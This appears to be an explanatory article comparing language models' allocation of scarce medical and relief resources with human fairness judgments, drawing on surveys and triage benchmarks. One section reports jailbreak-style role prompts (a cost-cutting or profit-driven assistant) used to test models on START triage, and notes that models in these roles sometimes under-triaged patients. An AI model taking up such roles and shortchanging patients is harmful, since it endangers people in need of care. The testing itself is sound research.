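# Do language models allocate scarce resources as people think fair, and how does framing change the answer?

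## Scarce resources, allocation principles and what counts as agreement

Distributive justice is the part of ethics that deals with who should receive what when people have competing claims. Its questions are hardest when there is too little of something that can save a life, such as donor organs, intensive-care beds or medicine. Hospitals and governments have used committees, points systems and queues to decide such cases. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now used in medical and administrative work where these choices arise, and researchers have begun to compare the models' choices with people's in the same cases.

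### Two villages and twelve doses

A flood has cut off two villages, A and B, each with 8 patients who have the same infection. The villages have 12 doses of a drug that treats it, and each patient needs one dose. In village A, where the illness is further advanced, a patient has no chance of surviving without a dose and a 0.3 chance with one. In village B, a dose raises the chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9. The villages bought the doses together before the flood, and A and B paid in the ratio 5 to 7.

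With no doses, 2.4 patients would survive on average, all in B. Each dose adds 0.3 expected survivors if sent to A and 0.6 if sent to B.

| Rule | Doses to A | Doses to B | Expected survivors in A | Expected survivors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6 | 6 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Worst-off first | 8 | 4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Greatest total benefit | 4 | 8 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
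| Shares by contribution | 5 | 7 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| Coin flip over which village is fully served | 8 or 4 | 4 or 8 | 1.8 on average | 6.0 on average | 7.8 on average |

Need is how badly off a person will be without the resource, and allocating by need serves the worst off first. Untreated patients in A all die, so A receives a dose for every patient and B receives the remaining 4. *Competing principles for allocating health care resources* (Carter, Gordon and Watt, 2016) distinguishes three other senses of need: a poor starting state, the capacity to benefit, and the amount of resources needed to exhaust that capacity. The first sense gives A 8 doses and B 4. Capacity to benefit is twice as large in B, so dividing the doses in proportion to it gives A 4 and B 8. Each village could use exactly 8 doses, so the third sense gives each 6.

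Total benefit is the sum of the gains over all recipients, here expected lives saved, and maximizing it favors B. In the table, moving a dose from B to A loses 0.6 expected survivors in B and gains 0.3 in A, so a person who prefers the worst-off-first split must count one survivor in A as worth at least two in B. The result also depends on which gains are added up. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) ask whether to save one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds with 10 years each. Saving the three 70-year-olds saves more lives, but saving the 20-year-old could save 60 years of life rather than 30.

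Equality can mean equal amounts, equal chances or equal results. The 6 and 6 split gives the villages equal amounts. If each village then draws lots among its own patients, everyone has a 0.75 chance of a dose, the same chance as under the coin flip over villages. Persad and colleagues regard equal chances as the natural form of equality for things like organs, which can't be divided. But with equal chances of a dose, a patient in A survives with probability 0.225 and a patient in B with probability 0.75. The villages can have equal results, 2.4 survivors each, only if A gets 8 doses, B gets none and four go unused. If every dose is used, the 8 and 4 split comes closest to equal results, and it is only by coincidence that this is also the split by need. In an example from Carter and colleagues, two people start equally ill and share six treatments, but one responds much less well. Splitting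 by need gives them three treatments each, while equal final health would take about 5.3 for the person who responds less well and 0.7 for the other.

A lottery gives each claimant an equal chance through a random draw. It is quick and hard to corrupt, but it ignores differences between claimants. Persad and colleagues object to drawing lots between someone who would gain 40 years and someone who would gain 4 months. Hulsbergen, Eijkholt and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, would therefore use a lottery only among patients with roughly similar prognoses, which would rule it out between the two villages and allow it within each. Real medical lotteries are rare. *Lottery or Triage?* cites one in Oregon, which allocated places in the public insurance program Medicaid.

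Merit is a claim based on what a person has done, either a contribution that earns priority or blameworthy conduct that loses it. The 5 and 7 split is a rather weak example, since paying for a stock looks as much like buying as like deserving. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a survey in Jordan, financial contributions were among the grounds for priority that respondents chose least. Past organ donors, an example from Persad and colleagues, have a stronger claim. Blame is even more contested, and Hulsbergen and colleagues reject it outright as a basis for triage. Priority for a nurse because she will go on to treat others belongs with total benefit, since it is based on the lives she will save rather than on what she has done.

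Persad and colleagues conclude that any defensible allocation system must combine several principles. People who accept the same principles can therefore still disagree about how much weight each should get.

### Asking people and asking a model

A vignette is a short written scenario whose details researchers vary to see which ones change the answer. In *Public attitudes toward allocating scarce resources in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Buckwalter and Peterson (2020) gave 622 US residents a vignette about a hospital adopting a triage policy. They randomly assigned each participant to read about one of four policies (the most seriously ill first, the most lives saved, order of arrival, or importance to society), with supplies either plentiful or scarce. Participants rated the policy on a seven-point scale. Nothing else in the text varied, so the researchers could attribute differences in the ratings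 to those two details. Under scarcity, priority for the most seriously ill scored highest.

The same text can be given to a language model almost unchanged, but interpreting the model's answer takes more care. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It computes a probability for every candidate for the next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At 0 it takes the most likely candidate each time, and at 1 it draws at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a split of 6 and 6 on one run and 4 and 8 on the next. If a model recommends the equal split in 70% of runs, two runs of the same question will disagree about whether to recommend it 42% of the time.

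Researchers deal with this by asking many times. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, took 14 choices between two kidney patients from an earlier study of people, kept the original order, and ran each model on the full set 60 times. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, treated each conversation as one participant. The model had its earlier answers available within a session, as a person would remember them, but started each new session with no history. Sixty sessions with one model are still not equivalent to sixty people with their own convictions, and Hosseini and colleagues report that individual models often give their usual answer in most trials.

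### Two measures of agreement

Suppose 60% of people choose the equal split for the villages, 40% choose the greatest total benefit, and a model always chooses the equal split. Majority match is how often a model's usual answer is the one most people gave, and here it is perfect. Distribution match is how closely the spread of a model's answers follows the spread of people's answers, and it is poor because the model never gives the answer that 40% of people chose.

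For questions with two answers, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured distribution match in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They asked the model once for each human judgment, then took the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model runs that gave a particular answer. Zero is a perfect match. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), who also reported majority match in *Fair Like Us?*, paired each model session with one human participant and counted how often the two gave the same answer. That count does not measure distribution match, as the arithmetic for the 60 to 40 case shows.

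| How often the model picks the 60% option | Majority match | Difference in shares | Expected agreement in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Yes | 0.40 | 60% |
| 60% of runs | Yes | 0 | 52% |
| 45% of runs | No | 0.15 | 49% |

The model that exactly reproduces the human spread of answers agrees with its human partner less often than the model that always sides with the majority. The model in the bottom row usually gives the minority answer, yet its spread is closer to the human spread than that of the model that always sides with the majority. Any claim that a model "agrees with people" therefore depends on the measure. In the tests by Han and colleagues, the small model Phi-4-14B gave the same answer as its human partner 67% of the time and matched the majority on 82% of questions.

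A model that always gives the majority answer matches people closely where they are nearly unanimous and poorly where they are split. If 95% of people agree, the share of model answers favoring the majority option differs from the human share by only 0.05; at an even split, the difference is 0.5. Russo and colleagues saw this pattern in 1,618 everyday dilemmas from an online forum, with models from 2025 and earlier. OpenAI's GPT models differed from people by about 0.25 on average and by about 0.34 on the dilemmas that divided people most. Dickerson and colleagues found that models' answers also varied less than people's in kidney choices. People picked the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while eight models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, did so in between 0.2% and 6%.

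Neither measure captures the reasons for a choice. Two respondents may both choose 6 and 6, one because the villages deserve equal amounts and the other because each village could use the same number of doses, 8. They would choose differently if one village had more patients. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that, in moral judgments more generally, the strongest models often matched the majority verdict but gave reasons that differed systematically from those of human annotators.

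### Rewording and new facts

An equivalent rewording changes the words, order or format of a question but leaves every fact relevant to the choice the same. Examples are listing village B before village A, or writing "a 0.7 chance of death" instead of "a 0.3 chance of survival". If such a rewording changes the answer, the change is a framing effect and needs an explanation.

New facts, however, can justify a different answer. Suppose a doctor reports that treated patients in B survive with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9. A dose now adds 0.2 in B and 0.3 in A, so sending 8 doses to A and 4 to B gives the greatest total benefit, the reverse of before. A model that had been maximizing survivors should switch, while one that had been serving the worst off first should keep its original allocation. Whether a fact is relevant thus depends partly on the principle being applied, so a relevant change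 may alter the answer but need not.

Studies do not always distinguish a change in wording from a change in the case itself. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, put 208 rare-disease cases to 11 models and found that the value behind a model's choice varied strongly with who was to decide (a committee, a medical team or an individual). They describe this as a framing effect, but the cases also differed in other respects. Of the responses they could use to study justice across decision-makers, 324 came from committee cases, 27 from medical teams and 6 from individuals, so the association cannot show the effect of changing only the decision-maker. That change may also not be an equivalent rewording, since a patient deciding about her own treatment has reasons that a budget committee does not.

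*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) has a more controlled design, though its scenario concerns insider trading. Each test changed one class of "morally inert" surface features, and the researchers sampled every version 300 times. Some models' verdicts shifted severely. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rule in 27,000 trials, which may mean that their judgment is steady or only that they recognized a published test. According to *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), a model can also keep its stance when researchers paraphrase a dilemma or reorder the instructions, yet change it when they turn a positive proposal into a negative one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how a prompt narrates the events from how it requires the model to answer, for instance by choosing from fixed labels.

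### The role in the prompt

A prompt can cast the model as an outside allocator, who holds the 12 doses and has no stake in the result; as an adviser, who recommends a split that a district official will accept or reject; or as a claimant, such as a resident of village A who learns that A will get 4 doses and must say whether that is acceptable. The facts about the patients stay the same, but different reasons apply in each role. Most people would forgive a resident of A, but not the official, for favoring A. Changing the role therefore changes more than the wording, so a fair comparison puts people and models in the same role.

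Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared two division problems with the same structure, one with the decision-maker outside the group and one with the decision-maker among the recipients. The answers of four 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) differed significantly between the two problems, while people's did not. In further runs, models sometimes favored their own share and sometimes sacrificed it. *ABHBench* (2026) casts the model as an android in the middle of a situation, but in one version the model is an observer and only states what it would prefer the android to do. This switch also changed decisions, in a direction that depended on the model. Han and colleagues cast models as claimants throughout because, they said, earlier allocation studies had cast them as planners. They gave the models the same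 bundles and questions as the human participants.

The question can vary even within one role. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates what is right, what people would do, and what the model itself would do. An official could say without contradiction that the right split between the villages is 6 and 6, that people would choose 4 and 8, and that her own choice would be 5 and 7. A study that compares people's answers to one of these questions with a model's answers to another may therefore find a disagreement that does not exist.

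## What people judge fair when there is too little for everyone

People can judge different divisions fair when the reasons behind the claims change, even if the numbers stay the same. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) showed this in *On Dividing Justly* with a shipment of 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados to be divided between two people, Jones and Smith. Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980. Each applicant got one problem at the end of the entrance examination and had five minutes to mark the most just division on a short list.

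### Vitamins, tastes and beliefs

In the need version, Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. Both men care only about getting as much of the vitamin as possible, and they cannot trade afterwards. In the taste version, Jones will pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith likes both equally and will pay up to $0.50 a pound. In the belief version, the vitamin figures are only what each man believes, and nobody knows the true content.

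| Jones gets | Smith gets | Benefit to Jones | Benefit to Smith | Need (163 people) | Taste (122 people) | Belief (145 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 | 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 | 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 900 | 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
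| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200 | 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

Benefits are milligrams in the need version and the milligrams recipients believe they get in the belief version. In the taste version, Yaari and Bar-Hillel measure benefits by how many cents recipients are willing to pay.

Avocados are useless to Jones, so the question is how to divide the grapefruit. If Jones gets *g* of them and Smith gains *c* from each piece of fruit, their benefits are equal when 100*g* = *c*(24 − *g*), which gives *g* = 24*c*/(100 + *c*). When *c* is 50, Jones gets 8. This division is equitable, meaning that it makes the recipients' benefits as equal as possible, each measured by the recipient's own values. The total benefit is greatest if Jones gets all 12, because a grapefruit does twice as much for him as for Smith. In the need version, 82% chose the equitable division and 2% chose the greatest total.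 In the taste version, the greatest total was the most popular answer, with 35%.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then gave other applicants a need version in which Smith gets only 20 milligrams from each piece of fruit. The equitable division now gives Jones 4 grapefruit and leaves both men with 400 milligrams, and 82% of 146 people chose it. This result rules out the explanation that people had originally followed a bargaining rule, which gives both men the same fraction of the most they could have had. In the original problem, each man could have had at most 1,200 milligrams, so the bargaining rule and the equitable division both gave Jones 8 grapefruit. In the new version, Smith's maximum falls to 480 milligrams but the bargaining rule still gives Jones 8 grapefruit, and only 7% of respondents chose that division.

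Most people accepted the equitable division when it gave the two men 44% less of the vitamin than the greatest possible total, but most rejected it when the loss was 69%. The loss is 11% in the original problem, 44% when Smith gets 20 milligrams from each piece of fruit, and 69% when he gets 9.1. In that last case, the equitable division gives Jones 2 grapefruit and leaves each man with about 200 milligrams. Only 38% of 52 people chose it, and 27% gave each man half the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados.

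Respondents did not compensate Smith in the same way for liking fruit less. When the most he would pay fell from $0.50 to $0.20 a pound, the share choosing equal benefits dropped from 28% to 6%, and the share giving Jones all the grapefruit rose from 35% to 47%. Respondents evidently saw a poor metabolism, but not a mild preference, as a reason to give a person more. This is not a framing effect, since the reason a person benefits little from a resource is a relevant fact. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the taste version also introduced prices, which may have led some people to think of a shop, where the fruit goes to whoever will pay more.

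The belief version split people on whether mistaken beliefs should count. A third of respondents divided both fruits equally, consistent with the view that if the two men's bodies work alike, their opinions about vitamins don't justify unequal shares. Half instead equalized the amounts of vitamins the men believed they would get. So did more than half of 44 economists and economics students, who had several weeks to think about it.

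Even when the problem was about needs, people's judgments depended on more than the size of the benefits. In another version, Jones needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, and to absorb it he also needs half as much of a second vitamin, found only in avocados. Smith needs only the second vitamin. The possible pairs of benefits are the same as in the original problem, so a rule that considers only benefits must pick the same pair in both. Among 110 people, 37% chose 800 for each man and 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith. (By mistake, the list omitted the option of 900 and 750.) The 1,200 and 600 division may have appealed to people because it gives each man 6 avocados, the only fruit both can use.

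Later questionnaires, including one by Herreiner and Puppe (2007), tested similar rules against each other. Konow (2003), in *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, admired the fruit problems but suspected that many were too complicated for most people to judge by moral intuition. This objection applies less to the 82% majorities than to the scattered answers to the harder versions. But the answer sheet listed the vitamins each man would receive, which probably made the equal amounts easy to spot.

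### Need, effort and total benefit

Konow reviewed surveys and experiments from several disciplines to find out which theories of justice describe the judgments of people with nothing at stake. He concluded that people apply three principles, with weights that depend on the situation: meeting basic needs, rewarding people in proportion to the contributions they control, and increasing the total benefit.

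Need matters in this account, but it does not override other considerations. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had groups of five students agree on a rule for distributing incomes before the students knew which incomes they would receive. Only one of 81 groups chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. The great majority chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. The students had money at stake, so their choices may reflect caution as well as fairness, but people who answered the fruit question similarly limited the priority they gave the worse-off man. Need carries little weight in judgments about ordinary pay. In a US survey cited by Konow, 6% of 967 people thought it fairer to pay wages according to economic need than according to how hard people work.

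In Konow's own, more precise experiment on contributions, pairs of students prepared letters for mailing, and a third student, paid a fixed fee, divided each pair's joint earnings. When every letter earned 50 cents, the third students on average divided the money in proportion to what each worker had earned. In another treatment, both workers prepared the same number of letters, and their earnings differed only because the experimenter had assigned them different rates. Here 87% of the third students split the money equally, rewarding the work and ignoring the luck of the assigned rate. Farwell and Weiner found that undergraduates applied a similar distinction to illness, judging a person's claim weaker if that person was responsible for the illness.

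People also care about the total, though less consistently. Konow asked about a government that could give two farmers separate plots, yielding 150 and 90 bushels of wheat, or have them share the better plot and produce 100 each. Of 104 people, 62% thought it fair to choose the separate plots, which yield 40 bushels more in total. Support was no higher when the better plot yielded 200 bushels instead of 150, with 55% of 109 people calling the choice fair. In another question, Jane has baked 6 pies for two friends, Ann and Betty, and Betty enjoys pie twice as much. Of 211 people, 56% gave each friend 3 pies and 40% gave Betty 4. Only 4% gave Ann more to make up for enjoying pie less, and few people compensated for lesser enjoyment in the taste version of the fruit problem either.

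Konow argues that people often choose equal amounts by default, when they lack information about anything else. He cites an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which pairs bargained over lottery tickets for prizes of different value. Pairs who knew the values tended to divide the tickets unequally to equalize their expected winnings, while pairs who did not know them tended to divide the tickets equally. When many respondents to a short vignette choose equal shares, it may therefore be only because the vignette left out something they wanted to know.

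Theorists such as the political philosopher Michael Walzer, Konow's main opponents, hold that different social goods should be distributed by different principles. Konow replies that the principles are general and only their weights vary. On either view, people's judgments about wages or wheat are a poor guide to how they want ventilators allocated, so medical choices need to be studied separately.

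### Hospital policies during the pandemic

The experiment in which US residents rated a hospital's triage policy was one of three that Buckwalter and Peterson ran in April and May 2020, with 1,868 participants in total. Their second experiment repeated the scarcity conditions with new participants and added versions in which the hospital could take equipment from one patient to give it to another. Under the policy based on order of arrival, patients in these versions kept their equipment until they recovered or died. The table gives average scores from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

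| Policy | Enough for everyone | Scarcity, first experiment | Scarcity, second experiment | Taking equipment from patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most seriously ill first | 5.73 | 5.10 | 4.70 | 4.05 |
| Most lives saved | 5.36 | 4.59 | 4.58 | 3.86 |
| Order of arrival | 5.08 | 3.50 | 3.53 | 4.54 |
| Importance to society | 3.38 | 2.23 | 2.69 | 2.32 |

Scarcity lowered the score of every policy, and the score for order of arrival fell the most. Priority for the most seriously ill scored higher than saving the most lives by half a point in the first experiment but by only 0.12 in the second, so the evidence that people prefer it is weak. The policy descriptions did not specify whether the most seriously ill patients could recover. Some participants may have pictured patients whom treatment would save, in which case the two policies would often favor the same people.

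The scores are an imperfect measure of fairness because each one averages agreement that the policy is a good one with willingness to choose that hospital for oneself or a loved one, which brings in self-interest. Averages across people also do not show how many held a minority view. In the first experiment, though, people disagreed more about order of arrival under scarcity (standard deviation 1.63) than about the two leading policies (about 1).

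The third experiment tested whether people would still support saving the most lives if doing so disadvantaged a particular group. In the scenario, a hospital learns that members of the group are less likely to recover and therefore get lower priority. It either keeps its policy or gives the group the same priority as everyone else, in which case fewer patients recover overall. For people of color, equal priority scored 4.91 and the original policy 3.90. The gap was smaller for people with disabilities (4.66 against 4.20) and elderly people (4.68 against 4.48), and it reversed for people with substance use disorders (4.39 against 4.74). Only the difference for people of color was statistically significant. Buckwalter and Peterson suggest that participants wanted to redress the unjust conditions that had made people of color more vulnerable to the disease.

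### Choosing between two patients

Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe to choose between individual patients. The paper is about triage in disasters such as wars, terror attacks and pandemics, but it uses a narrow scenario in which an ethics committee has one ventilator for two patients who would almost certainly die without it. The researchers randomized eight details of each patient so they could estimate how much each detail changed a patient's chance of being selected, averaged over the others.

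| Detail of the patient | Compared with | Change in chance of selection, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival | 20% chance | +29.9 |
| 50% chance of survival | 20% chance | +18.6 |
| Aged 75 | Aged 25 | −28.3 |
| Aged 50 | Aged 25 | −11.5 |
| Has children | No children | +9.4 |
| Vaccinated | Not vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Does volunteer work | Does none | +3.8 |
| Overweight | Not overweight | −3 |
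| Has a disability | No disability | −1 (not statistically significant) |

Survival chances and age mattered most. Parenthood and vaccination had moderate effects, so people gave some weight to a patient's value to others. Buckwalter and Peterson's participants, however, had rejected "importance to society" as a policy. People may object to a hospital ranking everyone by social worth but still favor a particular patient who has children.

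After making their choices, participants rated the fairness of eight procedures on a scale from 1 to 6. They rated priority for those most likely to survive highest (5.0), followed by priority for the youngest (4.4) and the sickest (4.2). First come, first served scored 3.3, and a lottery came last with 2.4. The rating for putting the sickest first is hard to reconcile with the choices, which strongly favored patients with better chances of survival. Even among participants who called that procedure fair, the advantage of a patient with an 80% chance of survival was only 7.9 points smaller. As in the pandemic experiments, the description of the procedure mentioned suffering but not poor odds. Human benchmarks for the same dilemma can therefore differ depending on whether people rate a principle or choose between patients.

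Support for lotteries also looks different in participants' choices. In the last five of ten pairs, participants could leave the decision to chance. They did so in 20.3% of pairs, but 61.6% of participants used the option at least once. There were few ties for a lottery to break, because survival chances and ages each had three equally likely values, so the two patients differed in at least one of them in about eight of every nine pairs. Many participants who chose the lottery must therefore have declined to rank patients who differed in survival chances or age.

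The two surveys differ on patients who are already receiving treatment. Buckwalter and Peterson's participants preferred a policy of never taking equipment from a patient. In Keßler and Krumpal's survey, whether a patient was already on a ventilator made no difference to participants' choices. One likely reason is that Buckwalter and Peterson described the hospital taking lifesaving equipment from one patient to give it to another, which draws attention to the removal, while Keßler and Krumpal listed "already ventilated" as one of eight items in a profile. People's views on age may be similarly easy to shift. Buckwalter and Peterson cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which participants were split on giving a ventilator to a 25-year-old ahead of a 65-year-old who had arrived first. Approval was higher after the researchers asked participants to reason as if they did not know which patient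 they would be.

### Food, water and shelter

Relief supplies such as food and water can be divided, whereas a ventilator can serve only one of two patients at a time. The closest evidence in Konow's review on dividing such supplies is a scenario about a grant to an impoverished nation. Respondents considered it fair to meet basic needs for food, shelter and clothing, but they gave those needs less weight as meeting them sacrificed more efficiency, and eventually they favored efficiency. Most people made the same kind of trade-off in the fruit problems, giving up equal benefits once the loss became large enough.

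The review also describes a survey in which Frey and Pommerehne asked German and Swiss households about a seller of bottled water at a sightseeing point on an unusually hot day, when hikers wanted more water than was available. Of 452 respondents, 78% thought it unfair to raise the price. The increase was more acceptable when hot days were normal for the season, so that hikers could have brought their own drinks. Most respondents rejected selling scarce water to whoever would pay the most, but the question did not cover who should get the water instead.

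### Who answered, and where

Some of these judgments vary little between countries. Raising the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm seemed unfair to 82% of 107 Canadians and to 83% of 215 people in Germany and Switzerland. In 1990, before Russia's market reforms, 66% of Russian respondents and 68% of Americans thought it unfair to raise the price of flowers for a holiday. In each of 13 countries surveyed, including Japan and several in Eastern Europe, a majority said equal shares of income and wealth would not be fair.

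People in different countries agree less when principles of fairness conflict. Murphy-Berman and colleagues asked students in India and the United States to divide a bonus between a needy worker and a deserving one, and the Indian students favored the needy worker significantly more than the American students did. Gaertner and colleagues asked students in several countries to choose between basic training for a disabled person and advanced education for an intelligent child. In every country, most students preferred to help the disabled person, but the size of the majority varied by up to 27 percentage points. Konow attributes such differences to people giving different weights to the same principles. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because almost any difference between countries can be described as a difference in weights.

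The medical evidence comes from a narrower group. Buckwalter and Peterson recruited only US residents. Keßler and Krumpal recruited from an online panel, taking only members who lived in North America or Europe and could answer in English. The panel members averaged 16.3 years of education. Keßler and Krumpal expect people in more collectivist cultures to decide differently, and they call for replications elsewhere. The answers to the fruit problems come from young, mostly native-born Israelis, more than half of whom had done military service.

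National averages can also hide large differences within a country. Konow cites Belgian research in which students, parents and a representative sample of adults gave broadly similar answers about fair pay. But views on triage differed widely between communities in the public discussions that Daugherty Biddison and colleagues organized in Maryland before the pandemic. In Howard County, 83% of participants said that allocating treatment to maximize benefits was always or often acceptable, compared with 33% in East Baltimore, an area with many traditionally Black communities. A model that calls such a policy acceptable would match the majority view in Howard County but not in East Baltimore.

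## Need against expected benefit in triage and housing

Prioritizing the worst off and prioritizing whoever would gain most from help often lead to the same choice. They conflict when the worst off are also the hardest to help, as in the two flooded villages, and the same conflict can arise in housing. Suppose a city has one place in a supported-housing program, and households that miss out get a shelter bed.

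| Household | Risk of returning to homelessness with a shelter bed | Risk with supported housing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 3 | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

Household 1 has the greatest need, and household 2 would benefit most. Household 3 has the best prospects with or without the program, but neither principle favors it.

### Why disaster triage and homelessness services differ

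*Syn-STARTS* (Hagiwara, Nonaka et al., 2025) describes START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), the most widely used method for sorting casualties after a disaster. A responder works through five checks and stops at the first one that assigns a color.

1. A patient who can walk gets a green tag (minor).
2. If a patient is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. The tag is red (immediate) if breathing starts and black (expectant or deceased) if it does not.
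3. A patient taking more than 30 breaths a minute gets a red tag.
4. A patient with no pulse at the wrist, or whose skin takes more than two seconds to regain its color after being pressed, gets a red tag.
5. A patient who cannot follow simple commands gets a red tag. Anyone left gets a yellow one (delayed).

START combines need and expected benefit. Patients with black tags have the most extreme need but receive only comfort care, because treatment would probably not save them. Among patients who can be saved, the most urgent go first.

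Homelessness services in North America give need more weight. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff use a questionnaire to score each household's vulnerability and give priority to those at greatest risk. More than a thousand communities have used one called the VI-SPDAT, although critics say it is biased against some groups and oversimplifies people's needs. US federal policy requires these services to consider vulnerability.

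Scarcity may explain part of the difference. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) analyzes a hospital with too few ventilators, where treatment improves every patient's prospects by the same factor and so adds most for patients who already had better prospects. In this model, the planner should favor total benefit when ventilators are very scarce and many patients are vulnerable, and favor the worst off when more ventilators are available. But supported housing is also very scarce, and its official rules still put the most vulnerable first. Pokharel and colleagues attribute such differences to each field's social and political history. The kind of help probably matters too. A responder can often tell that a patient is beyond saving, while few households are beyond help and the long-term effect of housing is hard to predict.

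In practice, homelessness services also consider benefit. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier research in which caseworkers with discretion sometimes favored less vulnerable households that would gain more from intensive help. Software can obscure the choice between need and benefit. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that developers often conflated predicting who is at risk with deciding who should get help. In the example above, a perfect prediction of risk would rank household 1 first without showing that household 2 would benefit three times as much.

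### Testing models on mass-casualty rules

*TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) tests language models with 87 questions used to train medical staff in START and JumpSTART, its version for children. Each question describes one patient. The prompt tells the model it is an emergency doctor at a stadium bombing and asks it to assign the patient to one of the four categories. For example, a man with a neck wound, slow-returning skin color and no response to commands belongs in red, while a drunk 21-year-old shouting that his arm hurts belongs in green. The prompt describes the categories but does not list the START checks, so to answer correctly a model must either have learned them in training or reach the same answer without them.

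The six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are out of date. All except the smallest, Mistral 7B, consistently did better than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. That is a low standard, because 33 of the 87 patients belong in the red ("immediate") category, so a program that always answered "immediate" would score 38%. Hagiwara and colleagues later reran the 54 adult questions. GPT-4 got 72% right, Mixtral 8x22B 64%, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku 57% each, and Mistral 7B 29%. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model that replaced Claude 3 Opus in the rerun, got 66%.

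Kirch and colleagues classified errors by whether the model gave a patient too much or too little care. The commercial models mostly gave too much, while the two open models, Mistral and Mixtral, mostly gave too little. In the journal version of the study, *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025) call too little care the more serious error because it neglects a patient in need. That is less clear in a disaster, where giving a red tag to someone with a minor injury can make another patient lose their turn. The benchmark cannot measure this harm because it scores each patient separately.

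It also provides little evidence about how models handle the conflict between need and benefit. That conflict is sharpest for dying patients whom treatment would not save, and only 7 of the 87 questions describe a patient with a black tag. In most of the others, need and benefit support the same decision, and the difficulty is interpreting the symptoms.

Some of the errors may also come from how the cases are described. Hagiwara and colleagues had a language model write 2,000 new cases and used software to check that the vital signs in each one led to the intended tag. Three doctors could not tell a sample of these cases from the originals. On sets of the new cases with the same mix of tags as the adult questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 66% to 92% and GPT-4's from 72% to 85%. The new cases state the facts that START requires, while some of the originals leave some to be inferred,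 so the original scores seem to understate how well the models apply the rules.

### Adding an ethical principle or a role

Kirch and colleagues also asked the questions with extra instructions. One told the model to follow moral duties, and another told it to maximize overall happiness and well-being, the aim of utilitarian ethics. Two more were jailbreaks, prompts designed to override a model's safety training. One told the model to act as a cost-cutting healthcare assistant, and the other as a profit-driven doctor's assistant. The table converts their regression estimates into the chance of a correct answer on a case of average difficulty, which is not the same as an overall score.

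| Model | No extra instruction | Moral duties | Overall well-being | Cost-cutting role | Profit-driven role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 64% | 59% | 83% | 33% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 63% | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75% | 71% | 58% | 62% | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 68% | 52% | 56% | 42% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 24% | 23% | 37% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 20% | 22% | 14% | 21% |

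Some of the differences could be due to chance, including GPT-4's rise in the cost-cutting role. But the well-being instruction significantly lowered the accuracy of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. This is surprising, since START is meant to save as many lives as possible. Kirch and colleagues suggest that emphasizing ethics can impair decisions in emergencies. Another possible explanation is that the instruction also called for kindness and generosity, which don't help in deciding whether a patient taking 32 breaths a minute should get a red tag.

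Lower scores in the two roles are harder to interpret, because a model told to put profit first may be following that instruction rather than misjudging the patient. In one example, GPT-3.5, in the cost-cutting role, put a 13-year-old girl with an object lodged in her buttock in the minor category. She could not walk and belonged in the delayed category. The model's explanation mentioned that she could not walk but did not mention money, so it is unclear whether the role caused the error.

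All these scores measure agreement with professional rules, which can differ from lay intuition. Under START, having children does not affect a patient's priority, but the people Keßler and Krumpal surveyed favored parents. Kirch and colleagues did not collect human answers, reasoning that medical staff must follow the protocol whatever the average person would do. They also say that their test reflects Western practice, and cite a review of twenty triage systems for adults that found no single best one. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still disagree with both the public and responders trained in another system.

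### Newer models in emergency care

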